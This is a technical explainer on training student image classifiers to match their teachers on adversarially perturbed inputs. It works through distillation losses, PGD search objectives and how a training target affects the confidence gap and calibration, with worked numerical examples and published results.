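# Training a student network to match its teacher on perturbed inputs, and whether this narrows the confidence gap

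## Teachers, students and the confidence gap under perturbation

Knowledge distillation trains a small neural network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. Engineers train the teacher first, then keep its weights fixed while the student learns from its outputs, often together with the correct answers. Distillation is useful where the teacher is too slow or too large to run, such as on phones, in cars and in small medical devices. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which take in an image and output a probability for each class on a fixed list.

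A student that agrees with its teacher on ordinary images may disagree with it on slightly altered ones, so researchers have tried training students to match their teachers on altered images too. How well this works depends on how they define a match.

### Standard distillation

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1,\dots,z_C$ of $C$ classes into positive numbers that add up to one:

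$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The temperature $T$ is normally 1. Raising it flattens the distribution without changing the order of the classes. Logits of 6, 3 and 1 give probabilities of 0.947, 0.047 and 0.006 at $T=1$, and of 0.57, 0.27 and 0.16 at $T=4$. The largest probability is the network's confidence in its answer.

Ordinary training uses hard labels, which are 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other. A teacher supplies soft labels, the probabilities it assigns to all the classes, and these carry information that hard labels lack. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gives the example of handwritten digits. A good network may give one image of a 2 a probability of one in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7, and do the reverse for another 2. Those ratios show which 2s look like 3s, but probabilities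 this small hardly affect training. Hinton and colleagues therefore raised the temperature of both networks during training and set the student back to $T=1$ afterwards.

Training also needs a measure of how far the student's probabilities $q$ lie from the teacher's $p$. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

It is zero only when the two distributions are equal. It is not symmetric, since it weights each class by $p_i$. The cross-entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \log q_i$, differs from it by a term that depends on $p$ alone, so with a fixed teacher the two produce the same gradients for the student. With $y$ for the hard label and a subscript for the temperature, the 2015 loss amounts to

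$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,T^2\,\mathrm{KL}(p_T\,\|\,q_T) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(y, q_1)$$

The mixing weight $\alpha$ sets the balance between matching the teacher and predicting the correct label. Some papers attach $\alpha$ to the hard-label term instead, so a reported value is hard to interpret without the formula. Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results with a much lower weight on the hard labels. The factor $T^2$ compensates for the gradients from soft labels, which shrink as $1/T^2$; without it, changing the temperature would also change the balance between the terms. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, their large network made 67 test errors. A smaller network made 146 when trained without the large one, and 74 when also trained to match the large one's soft labels at a temperature of 20.

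Those are error counts, and a student can approach its teacher's error count without reproducing its outputs. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) measured the two separately for students trained only on the teacher's outputs. When a small network was distilled into a student with the same architecture on MNIST, with plenty of extra images, the two chose the same class on over 99% of test images. With a deeper network on CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in 100 classes, agreement was far lower, even though the student had the capacity to match its teacher. Adding more images raised agreement but lowered test accuracy. They traced much of the mismatch to optimisation, because the student did not fully match the teacher even on the images it trained on.

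Later work has not overturned this. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found teacher-student agreement below 100% in every setting it tested, and *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak link between agreement and performance in language models. Some disagreement between teacher and student is therefore normal even on unperturbed inputs, and a good test score is poor evidence that the disagreement is small.

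### Attacks and training against them

The perturbation ball around an input $x$ contains every input within a distance $\epsilon$ of it. The usual distance is the largest change to any single pixel:

$$B_\epsilon(x) = \{x' : \max_k |x'_k - x_k| \le \epsilon\}$$

A common radius for small colour photographs is 8/255, which allows every pixel to change at once, each by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps. An adversarial example is a point in the ball that the network misclassifies even though it classifies $x$ correctly.

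Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way to look for one. It usually starts from a random point of the ball and repeats the step

$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi\left(x^{(k)} + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(f(x^{(k)}), y)\right)$$

For each pixel, the gradient gives the direction of change that raises the loss $L$. The sign function keeps only the gradient's sign, so every pixel with a non-zero gradient moves by the same step $\eta$. The projection $\Pi$ then moves any pixel that has left the ball back to its edge. For example, with a radius of 8 and a step of 2, a pixel of brightness 100 whose gradient stays positive moves to 102, 104, 106 and 108. The fifth step takes it to 110, and the projection returns it to 108. PGD can also search for the point that maximizes a quantity other than classification loss, such as the distance between two networks' outputs.

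PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses were tightly clustered. This suggests that gradient methods seldom miss points with much higher loss, though they could not rule out isolated ones.

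The same paper set out adversarial training as a min-max problem over the network's weights $\theta$:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x' \in B_\epsilon(x)} L(f_\theta(x'), y)\right]$$

Adversarial training finds a harmful perturbation for each training image (the inner maximisation) and adjusts the weights to reduce its effect (the outer minimisation). Standard distillation doesn't search for such perturbations. *Adversarially Robust Distillation* (Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues, 2019) reports results for an ordinary teacher with 94.75% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a ten-class set of photographs. One student distilled from it reached 94.92%, and a smaller one reached 93.53%. All three networks scored 0% under a 20-step PGD attack.

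TRADES, a method from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, keeps the classification loss on the clean image and adds a penalty for any change in the network's output across the ball:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[L(f_\theta(x), y) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{x' \in B_\epsilon(x)} L(f_\theta(x), f_\theta(x'))\right]$$

The weight $1/\lambda$ controls the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 5 on CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD rose from 26.5% to 50.6% and clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7%. The penalty compares the network's output on an image with its own output on a perturbed copy, so it pushes the network towards a constant output around each image, regardless of what another network would output there.

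Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under a stated attack, so a weak attack makes it look too high. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built AutoAttack to address this problem. It combines two versions of PGD that set their own step size, a third gradient-based attack that looks for the nearest decision boundary, and Square Attack, which uses only the network's outputs. They ran it on more than 50 published models, and for 13 of them robust accuracy fell by over ten percentage points. AutoAttack remains a popular benchmark, according to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026).

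When training stops also matters. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network reached its lowest robust test error, 43.2%, soon after the first cut in the learning rate. By the end of training the error had risen to 51.4%, while the robust loss on the training images kept falling. They called this robust overfitting, and early stopping worked about as well against it as any other remedy they tried. Student networks also overfit this way. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) measures the effect as the student's best PGD accuracy during training minus its final PGD accuracy, and Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, trace part of it to the teacher's labels.

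### A definition of the gap

Robust accuracy concerns one network and the true label. To compare two networks, Lamb, Brunel and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Knowledge Distillation*, defined a faithful imitator. A student $f_s$ is an $(\epsilon,\delta)$-faithful imitation of a teacher $f_t$ around an input $x_0$ if their outputs differ by at most $\delta$ at every point of $B_\epsilon(x_0)$. They measure the difference on the class where it is largest. The smallest $\delta$ that satisfies the definition is the confidence gap:

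$$\delta^*(x_0) = \max_{x \in B_\epsilon(x_0)}\; \max_c\; \left|f_t^c(x) - f_s^c(x)\right|$$

Here $f^c$ is the probability of class $c$, so the gap lies between 0 and 1. Both networks receive the same perturbed input. If a perturbation lowers the teacher's confidence from 0.9 to 0.5, a faithful student's confidence must fall too. The gap cannot shrink as $\epsilon$ grows, and it is at least as large as the difference on the clean image.

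Researchers in software verification had already studied a closely related property. *ReluDiff* (2020) tries to prove that a compressed network's output stays within a fixed bound of the original's throughout a region of inputs. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, call this property $\varepsilon$-equivalence, where $\varepsilon$ is the output tolerance that Lamb and colleagues write as $\delta$. Deciding whether it holds for ReLU networks is coNP-complete, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. In practice, researchers settle for lower and upper bounds on the gap between the two outputs.

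Teuber and colleagues also study a weaker property, Top-1 equivalence, which requires only that the two networks predict the same class. A small gap can guarantee this. If the teacher's top class leads its second by more than $2\delta^*$ at some point in the ball, the student must predict the same class there, because each of the two probabilities can differ between the networks by at most $\delta^*$. However, the networks can predict the same class and still have a large gap. With ten classes, the teacher can give its top class a probability just above 0.1 while the student gives that class a probability of almost 1, a gap of nearly 0.9.

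### Robustness, faithfulness and calibration

A network is robust around an input if its answer stays the same throughout the ball. A student is faithful if its probabilities stay close to the teacher's there, which can be checked without true labels. Calibration is a property of one network over many inputs, and measuring it requires true labels. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) explain that if a network is calibrated, 80 of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should be correct. The usual summary measure, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the difference between confidence and accuracy over the bins. Lamb and colleagues call faithfulness "relative calibration", which can be confusing because a student can be perfectly calibrated relative to a teacher that is itself badly calibrated.

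A small invented case shows how far the three can come apart. Suppose there are two classes, and the student's logits are always exactly four times the teacher's. As Croce and Hein point out, multiplying all logits by a positive constant changes no decision. This student therefore has its teacher's clean accuracy and its teacher's true robust accuracy. Now take an image on which the correct class leads by 1.0 in the teacher's logits, and let that lead vary between 0.4 and 1.5 over the ball. The probabilities of the correct class, rounded, are:

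| Teacher's logit lead | Teacher | Student | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (lowest in the ball) | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.23 |
| 0.7 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.27 |
| 1.0 (clean image) | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.25 |
| 1.5 (highest in the ball) | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.18 |

Both networks classify every point of the ball correctly, and the confidence gap is 0.27. The gap occurs at neither the clean image nor the point where the correct class is weakest, so an attack that only tries to change the predicted label would move toward the wrong point.

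The table doesn't show which network is better calibrated. If images that the teacher scores at 0.73 are classified correctly 73% of the time, the student is overconfident. If they are classified correctly 98% of the time, the student's confidence is accurate and the teacher's is too low. Temperature scaling, a common fix for poor calibration, divides all logits by a constant fitted on held-out data. As *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes, it does not affect accuracy, but it changes the student's probabilities, so anyone who applies it after distillation has to measure the gap again.

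Lamb and colleagues argue that a faithful student of a robust, well-calibrated teacher will be well calibrated too. That seems right as long as the gap is small, but matching the teacher gives the student only the calibration the teacher has. A teacher found to be well calibrated on clean images may still be badly calibrated on perturbed ones.

### When confidence triggers a decision

The confidence gap matters because people use a network's confidence as well as its chosen class. Guo and colleagues describe a self-driving car that should rely more on its other sensors when its camera network has low confidence about an obstruction, and a diagnosis system that should hand low-confidence cases to a doctor. Suppose a hospital has tested a teacher, found that its answers above 0.9 are safe to act on, and then replaced it with the student from the table to save computing power. On the clean image,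 the teacher's confidence of 0.73 would have sent the case to a doctor, but the student's 0.98 would not. The hospital could not detect this difference by comparing accuracy figures, which would be the same for both networks.

Perturbations make this worse, because an attacker can target confidence directly. In *Calibration Attacks*, Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024) searched for perturbations that change a network's confidence without changing its predicted label. On CIFAR-100, they cut a network's average confidence from 0.916 to 0.465 with about 74 queries per image, while its accuracy stayed at 88.1%. The expected calibration error rose from 0.052 to 0.540. One detector had 98% accuracy on the ordinary, label-changing version of the attack but 65.5% on this one. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (2024) adds that defences built to protect accuracy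 do not sufficiently protect calibration. High robust accuracy therefore gives little assurance about a system that acts on a confidence threshold.

An operator can use a bound on the gap to set a confidence threshold. If the student's probabilities stay within 0.05 of the teacher's, the hospital can raise its threshold to 0.95. Whenever the student meets that threshold, the teacher would have given the same class a probability of at least 0.9. A gap of 0.27 would require a threshold of 1.17, which is impossible because probabilities cannot exceed 1. The guarantee also holds only for inputs around which someone has established the bound.

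## Choosing the loss: the teacher's clean output or its perturbed output as target

Standard distillation compares teacher and student on clean images only, so its loss doesn't limit the gap between them elsewhere in the perturbation ball. In adversarial distillation, a PGD-style search produces a perturbed image $x'$ from the clean image $x$ at each training step, and the student learns to match its teacher when it receives $x'$. The designer must choose whether the teacher receives $x$, which gives the student a clean target, or $x'$, which gives it a perturbed target.

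The teacher's clean and perturbed outputs are nearly the same target if its output barely changes within the perturbation ball. Otherwise, the two targets can push the student in opposite directions.

### Four losses in one notation

Let $p(x)$ be the teacher's probabilities on an image and $q(x)$ the student's, with a subscript $T$ where the temperature may differ from 1. The weight $\alpha$ always belongs to the term with the perturbed student input. For one training image, the losses of four methods are:

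$$\begin{aligned}
\mathcal{L}_{\text{ARD}} &= \alpha T^2\,\mathrm{KL}(p_T(x)\,\|\,q_T(x')) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(y, q_T(x))\\
\mathcal{L}_{\text{RSLAD}} &= \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(p(x)\,\|\,q(x')) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}(p(x)\,\|\,q(x))\\
\mathcal{L}_{\text{AdaAD}} &= \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(p_T(x')\,\|\,q_T(x')) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}(p(x)\,\|\,q(x))\\
\mathcal{L}_{\text{FD}} &= \alpha T^2\,\mathrm{KL}(p_T(x')\,\|\,q_T(x')) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(y, q(x))
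\end{aligned}$$

Goldblum and colleagues proposed adversarially robust distillation (ARD). *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation* (Zi, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) later introduced robust soft label adversarial distillation (RSLAD), and *Boosting Accuracy and Robustness of Student Models via Adaptive Adversarial Distillation* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced AdaAD. Lamb and colleagues proposed faithful distillation (FD).

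| Method | Target at $x'$ | Term on the clean image | Hard labels in the loss | $\alpha$ in the original experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARD | Clean | Cross-entropy with the true label | Yes, unless $\alpha=1$ | 1 by default, 0.93 on CIFAR-100 |
| RSLAD | Clean | KL to the teacher's clean output | No | Best at 5/6 |
| AdaAD | Perturbed | KL to the teacher's clean output | No | 1 |
| Faithful distillation | Perturbed | Cross-entropy with the true label | Yes, unless $\alpha=1$ | 0.5 on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (images of clothing), 1 on CIFAR-10 |

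The temperatures also differ. Goldblum and colleagues used 30 on CIFAR-10 and 5 on CIFAR-100, Zi and colleagues found that they could leave the temperature at 1, and Lamb and colleagues used 2.

These settings can vary between papers that use the same method. For their comparisons, Huang and colleagues ran ARD and RSLAD with $\alpha=1$, which removes RSLAD's clean-image term. Lamb and colleagues ran RSLAD with $\alpha=0.5$ and a temperature of 2. With $\alpha=1$ throughout, each of the four losses is a single KL term, and the methods differ only in the target, the temperature and its scaling factor, and how they search for $x'$.

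When $\alpha$ is 1, AdaAD and faithful distillation are almost the same method. Both search for the point where the two networks' outputs diverge most and train the student to match the teacher there. They differ only in the factor $T^2$, which is 4 at a temperature of 2. Multiplying a loss by 4 has the same effect on plain gradient descent as multiplying the learning rate by 4, unless another term such as weight decay is present. Lamb and colleagues used no weight decay for their CIFAR-10 student, so that student is in effect an AdaAD student with a larger learning rate. They did not include AdaAD in their comparison, but evidence about either method bears on the other. When $\alpha$ is below 1, the methods also differ because faithful distillation adds hard labels and AdaAD adds the teacher's clean output.

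The direction of the KL divergence matters when implementing these formulas because the two directions have different gradients. All four papers print the student first, while *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) puts the teacher first, as the formulas above do. The KL function in PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, takes the student's log-probabilities as its first argument but computes $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, so the order printed in the four papers may only reflect the order of the arguments in the code.

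### An example with three classes

Suppose that teacher and student produce these probabilities for one image:

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, clean image | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Teacher, perturbed image | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Student, perturbed image | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

The KL divergence from the clean target is

$$0.90\ln\tfrac{0.90}{0.88} + 0.07\ln\tfrac{0.07}{0.08} + 0.03\ln\tfrac{0.03}{0.04} \approx 0.002,$$

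and from the perturbed target it is

$$0.80\ln\tfrac{0.80}{0.88} + 0.15\ln\tfrac{0.15}{0.08} + 0.05\ln\tfrac{0.05}{0.04} \approx 0.029.$$

The networks differ most on class 1, by 0.08. The perturbed-target loss is 13 times the clean-target loss, and an engineer who watched only the clean-target loss would think the student had almost finished learning this image.

### The clean target as a soft label

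A clean-target loss is the adversarial training loss $\mathrm{CE}(y, q(x'))$ with the hard label $y$ replaced by the teacher's clean output, which gives $\mathrm{CE}(p(x), q(x'))$. As in standard distillation, this cross-entropy differs from the KL divergence only by a term that does not depend on the student. Melis and colleagues prove that the two therefore give the student identical updates for a fixed $x'$.

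The gradient follows in a few lines. Let $z_i$ be the student's logits on $x'$. Since $\log q_j = z_j - \log\sum_k \exp(z_k)$, the derivative of $\log q_j$ with respect to $z_i$ is $1-q_i$ when $i=j$ and $-q_i$ otherwise. Weighting these derivatives by the teacher's probabilities, which add up to one, gives

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z_i}\,\mathrm{KL}(p(x)\,\|\,q(x')) = q_i(x') - p_i(x).$$

This is the student's probability minus the teacher's, so gradient descent on the logits lowers the logit of any class to which the student gives more probability than the teacher does and raises the others.

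The same derivation works for the perturbed target, with $p_i(x')$ in place of $p_i(x)$. The two gradients therefore differ by $p(x')-p(x)$, the change in the teacher's output from the clean image to the perturbed one. In the example, the clean target gives a gradient of (−0.02, 0.01, 0.01) and the perturbed target gives (0.08, −0.07, −0.01), so the signs are opposite in all three classes. Training on the clean target would raise the student's confidence in class 1 from 0.88 towards 0.90. The loss would fall to zero while the confidence gap on the perturbed image grew from 0.08 to 0.10.

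With a hard label, the gradient for the correct class is $q_y - 1$, which is negative however confident the student becomes, so a larger lead over the other classes always lowers the loss. Melis and colleagues show that a soft label instead gives a finite optimum, where the student's logit for class $i$ exceeds its logit for class $j$ by $\log(p_i/p_j)$. In the example, the optimal lead of class 1 over class 2 is 2.55 with the clean target and 1.67 with the perturbed one.

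The hard-label term in ARD and faithful distillation can itself create a confidence gap. With no perturbation and a temperature of 1, matching the teacher with weight $\alpha$ and the true label with weight $1-\alpha$ is the same as matching the mixture $\alpha p + (1-\alpha)y$. If the teacher gives the correct class 0.60 and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the student that minimizes the loss gives it 0.80, a gap of 0.20 on a clean image. The hard label can also correct the teacher's mistakes, which helps accuracy but moves the student away from the teacher.

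### What each target controls

The triangle inequality separates the gap at a perturbed point into a part that clean-target training can reduce and a part that it cannot:

$$\underbrace{\max_c|q_c(x')-p_c(x')|}_{\text{gap at }x'} \;\le\; \underbrace{\max_c|q_c(x')-p_c(x)|}_{\text{distance from clean target}} + \underbrace{\max_c|p_c(x)-p_c(x')|}_{\text{teacher's drift}}$$

In the example, this inequality is 0.08 ≤ 0.02 + 0.10. Training on the clean target reduces the student's distance from that target but cannot change the drift, because the teacher's weights are fixed. The gap is also at least the difference between the two terms on the right, which here is 0.08. If a student fits the clean target perfectly throughout the ball, its distance from that target is zero, so its confidence gap equals the teacher's largest drift, whereas a student that fits the perturbed target perfectly throughout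 the ball has no gap.

The clean target controls robustness instead. If each of the student's probabilities at $x'$ differs from the clean target by less than half the teacher's lead on the clean input, the student must predict the teacher's clean label at $x'$. Melis and colleagues prove the same for logits. In the example, the teacher leads by 0.83 on the clean image, so each of the student's probabilities could differ from the clean target by up to 0.41 and the student would still predict class 1.

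A student that perfectly matched its teacher's clean output would give that same output throughout the ball around each image, even where a perturbation changes the teacher's answer. This helps explain why some students are more robust than their teachers. Goldblum and colleagues used ARD to distill an adversarially trained ResNet-18, a medium-sized image network, into another ResNet-18. Under a 20-step PGD attack, the teacher's accuracy was 44.46% and the student's was 51.21%.

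A student that perfectly matched its teacher's perturbed outputs would have exactly the teacher's robust accuracy, because it would copy the teacher's mistakes too. This is a drawback if the teacher is wrong on the perturbed image, and *Reliable Adversarial Distillation* (2021) identifies as a problem that teachers are unreliable on images perturbed against their students. One of Huang and colleagues' AdaAD students, trained with a larger search radius, reached 52.86% under AutoAttack, while its teacher reached 51.79%. A student that is more robust than its teacher cannot be an exact copy, so training on the perturbed target had not removed the gap between them.

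Lamb and colleagues expect RSLAD and faithful distillation to give similar results as the teacher becomes more robust, because $p(x')$ then approaches $p(x)$. The gradients confirm this if "robust" means that the teacher's probabilities hardly change, not just that its predicted class stays the same. In the two-class table of the previous section, the teacher classified every point in the ball correctly, but its confidence in the correct class fell from 0.73 on the clean image to 0.60.

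Teachers on CIFAR-10 are far from this limit. The teacher that Zi and colleagues used for their main experiments had 84.92% clean accuracy and 53.08% accuracy under AutoAttack, so for almost 32% of test images some perturbation turned a correct answer into a wrong one. For another class to overtake the top class, at least one of their two probabilities must change by at least half the top class's lead on the clean image. If that lead is 0.6 for such an image, the drift is at least 0.3 somewhere in the ball, and a student that fitted the clean target perfectly would have a confidence gap at least that large.

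### From KL divergence to the gap

Training reports a KL divergence, while an operator who sets a confidence threshold needs a difference in probability. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, connects them. With natural logarithms,

$$\max_c|p_c-q_c| \;\le\; \tfrac12\sum_c|p_c-q_c| \;\le\; \sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}.$$

The left-hand step holds because the differences add up to zero. Half of the total absolute difference therefore comes from classes where the teacher's probability is higher and half from classes where the student's is higher, so no single class can account for more than half. The right-hand step is Pinsker's inequality.

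In the example, the perturbed-target KL of 0.029 limits the gap at that point to at most 0.12, and the true gap is 0.08. The clean-target KL of 0.002 shows only that the student is within about 0.034 of the clean target. Limiting the gap also requires the teacher's drift, which the student's loss does not measure. Adding the drift of 0.10 gives a limit of about 0.13.

The inequality guarantees a small gap only when the KL divergence is very small. The hospital in the previous section needed a gap of at most 0.05, which a KL of 0.005 or less would guarantee. A KL of 0.02 guarantees a gap of at most 0.10, and a KL of 2 or more guarantees nothing. The bound can also be much larger than the actual gap, because KL is sensitive to ratios between small probabilities. If the teacher gives two classes 0.99 and 0.01 and the student gives them 0.999999 and 0.000001, the gap is only about 0.01, but the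 KL is 0.082 and the bound is 0.20.

A low training loss does not bound the confidence gap on every image, because the reported loss is an average. An average KL of 0.02 limits the average gap to 0.10, but one image in a hundred could still have a KL of 2, where the inequality allows any gap. The PGD search for $x'$ may also miss the point with the largest KL. A proof that the perturbed-target KL stays below $M$ throughout a ball would bound the confidence gap there by $\sqrt{M/2}$, but PGD does not provide one.

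Using a temperature of 2 causes a further problem because the loss then compares softened probabilities, and Pinsker's inequality bounds only the difference between those. In the example, the softened probabilities on the perturbed image are (0.594, 0.257, 0.149) for the teacher and (0.660, 0.199, 0.141) for the student. Their KL is 0.0114, which limits the difference for any class to 0.076. The largest softened difference is 0.066, within the limit, but the ordinary probabilities differ by as much as 0.08.

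If the student matches the teacher exactly at one temperature, it matches at every other, so the temperature doesn't change where the KL term reaches zero. It does change how much weight training gives to different mismatches. At ARD's temperature of 30, logits of 6, 3 and 1 become probabilities of about 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31, which are very different from the confidences an operator would see. An engineer who trains at a high temperature can also compute the KL at a temperature of 1 from the same logits with little extra compute, and that figure is a better measure of the gap.

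### Experiments that changed the target

The first two methods were designed to improve robust accuracy. Goldblum and colleagues used ARD to train MobileNetV2, which has about 5% of its teacher's parameters. On CIFAR-10 it reached 82.63% clean accuracy and 50.42% under 20-step PGD, while the same network with ordinary adversarial training reached 80.50% and 46.90%. On CIFAR-100 the ARD student's accuracy under attack was 27.64%, close to the teacher's 28.36% and well above the 22.80% from adversarial training.

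In RSLAD, Zi and colleagues then replaced the remaining hard labels with the teacher's clean output, both in the loss and in the search for perturbations. Their ResNet-18 student reached 51.49% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, compared with 49.19% for ARD and 49.23% for TRADES. Longer training explains some of this improvement, since ARD reached 49.70% when trained for the same 300 epochs. Neither change did much alone. Combining RSLAD's loss with ARD's search gave 49.94%, and combining ARD's loss with RSLAD's search gave 50.35%.

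Melis and colleagues compared clean-target losses on a smaller convolutional network, with the same architecture for teacher and student. Under AutoAttack at a radius of 8/255, the teacher had 42.48% accuracy. A student trained only with the clean-target KL on perturbed images reached 41.64%, and an RSLAD student reached 42.38%. A student trained only on clean images had 0.52% accuracy under the same attack. Perturbing the student's input made far more difference than RSLAD's extra term on clean images.

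Both Goldblum's and Zi's groups also tried the perturbed target, and both preferred the clean one. Goldblum and colleagues report that clean and robust accuracy fell, without giving figures. Zi and colleagues changed the target in the loss and in the search separately, keeping RSLAD's term on clean images as it was:

| Target for $x'$ in the loss | Target in the search | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
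|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 83.38% | 51.49% |
| Perturbed | Clean | 82.95% | 51.26% |
| Perturbed | Perturbed | 79.04% | 49.83% |

They conclude that the clean target is better. But changing the target only in the loss worsened either measure by less than half a percentage point, which could easily be chance variation between training runs. Most of the harm came when they also changed the search.

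The version in the bottom row has the same form as AdaAD, but Huang and colleagues got the opposite result with AdaAD. With one teacher, their ResNet-18 student reached 86.75% clean accuracy and 50.06% under AutoAttack, compared with 83.60% and 48.45% for RSLAD. With a more robust teacher, it reached 85.58% and 51.37%, compared with 83.52% and 48.66% for RSLAD. On CIFAR-100, the AdaAD student again had higher clean accuracy than RSLAD (62.19% vs. 59.55%) but slightly lower accuracy under AutoAttack (26.74% vs. 27.77%).

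They argue that a fixed target forces the student's output to be constant around each image, which makes the student too smooth and lowers its accuracy. A good teacher's output, they say, varies in ways worth copying. The gain in clean accuracy fits that argument. The evidence on robustness is weaker, because their RSLAD students scored about three points lower under AutoAttack than the one Zi and colleagues trained. The two groups used different teachers, training lengths and values of $\alpha$. Zi and colleagues also do not state whether their search used the teacher's gradients, as AdaAD's does. These experiments therefore do not establish which target gives higher robust accuracy.

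None of these comparisons measured the confidence gap. They are not evidence against using the perturbed target to make a student faithful, because a student can lose robust accuracy by copying its teacher more closely.

A clearer argument for the clean target is that it requires less computation. As Goldblum and colleagues point out, an engineer can compute and store the teacher's clean outputs before training starts, although random crops and flips complicate this. A perturbed target needs a new pass through the teacher at every training step, because $x'$ changes as the student learns. Goldblum and colleagues' larger teacher needs about 70 times as many arithmetic operations per image as the MobileNetV2 student. AdaAD and faithful distillation also run the teacher at every step of the search, typically ten times per training image. The method in the middle row of the table avoids most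 of that computation because it needs the teacher only after the search has finished, and it kept nearly all of RSLAD's accuracy. Zi and colleagues did not test whether it also narrows the gap.

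## Finding the worst perturbation at each training step

Every loss in the previous section depends on a perturbed image $x'$, and the student learns to match its target only at the perturbed images the search finds. In Zi and colleagues' experiments, changing the search objective had more effect than changing the target in the loss.

### The training loop

All the methods share one loop. For each batch of training images $x$ with labels $y$:

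1. Start near the clean image: $x^{(0)} = x + 0.001\,n$, where $n$ is random noise drawn from a standard normal distribution.
2. Run the student on $x^{(k)}$ and compute the quantity $J$ that the search maximizes. Some methods also run the teacher on $x^{(k)}$.
3. Compute the gradient of $J$ with respect to the image and take one step: $x^{(k+1)} = \Pi\left(x^{(k)} + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla J\right)$. Here the projection $\Pi$ also keeps each pixel within the valid brightness range.
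4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until $k$ reaches $K$, then set $x' = x^{(K)}$.
5. Compute the distillation loss at $x'$ and update the student's weights.

The usual settings for small colour photographs are a radius of 8/255, a step $\eta$ of 2/255 and $K=10$ steps. Lee, Cho and Kim (2023) used them for every method they compared in *Indirect Gradient Matching for Adversarial Robust Distillation*, and Huang and colleagues use them in the training command that accompanies their code. Ten steps can move a pixel by 20 brightness levels, and the ball is 16 levels wide, so the search can cross it with steps left to change direction.

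The noise in step 1 is tiny compared with the radius, but some searches need it. If the student already matches the teacher on the clean image, the distance between their outputs has zero gradient there, so a search that maximizes this distance cannot start.

### What the search maximizes

The five methods below use three different objectives. Four appeared in the previous section, and the fifth, MMARD, comes from Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025).

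| Search | Quantity maximized | Methods | Teacher's work in a ten-step search |
|---|---|---|---|
| True label | $\mathrm{CE}(y, q(x'))$ | ARD | None |
| Clean target | $\mathrm{KL}(p(x)\,\Vert\,q(x'))$ | RSLAD | One forward pass on the clean image |
| Joint | $\mathrm{KL}(p(x')\,\Vert\,q(x'))$ | AdaAD, faithful distillation, MMARD | Ten forward and ten backward passes |

An invented case with two classes shows how far apart these searches can end up. Both networks give the correct class a probability of 0.80 on the clean image. At three points in the ball, their probabilities for that class and the three objectives are:

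| Point | Teacher | Student | True-label objective | Clean-target objective | Joint objective | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.26 | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.43 | 0.013 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.25 |

The true-label search picks A, where the student makes a mistake. The teacher has lost nearly as much confidence there, so the two networks almost agree. The clean-target search picks B, where the student's probability has changed less than at A but its KL divergence from the clean target is larger. The teacher's output has shifted the same way, so the gap is only 0.02. Only the joint search picks C, where the networks disagree most. The clean-target objective is zero at C because the student's output is the same as on the clean image. A student trained with either of the first two searches might never be trained on C.

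On many images the first two searches behave similarly. Their gradients with respect to the student's logits are $q(x')-y$ and $q(x')-p(x)$, which are close if the teacher is confident and correct on the clean image. The searches differ most when the teacher is wrong, because the clean-target search pushes the student away from the teacher's wrong answer and possibly towards the right one.

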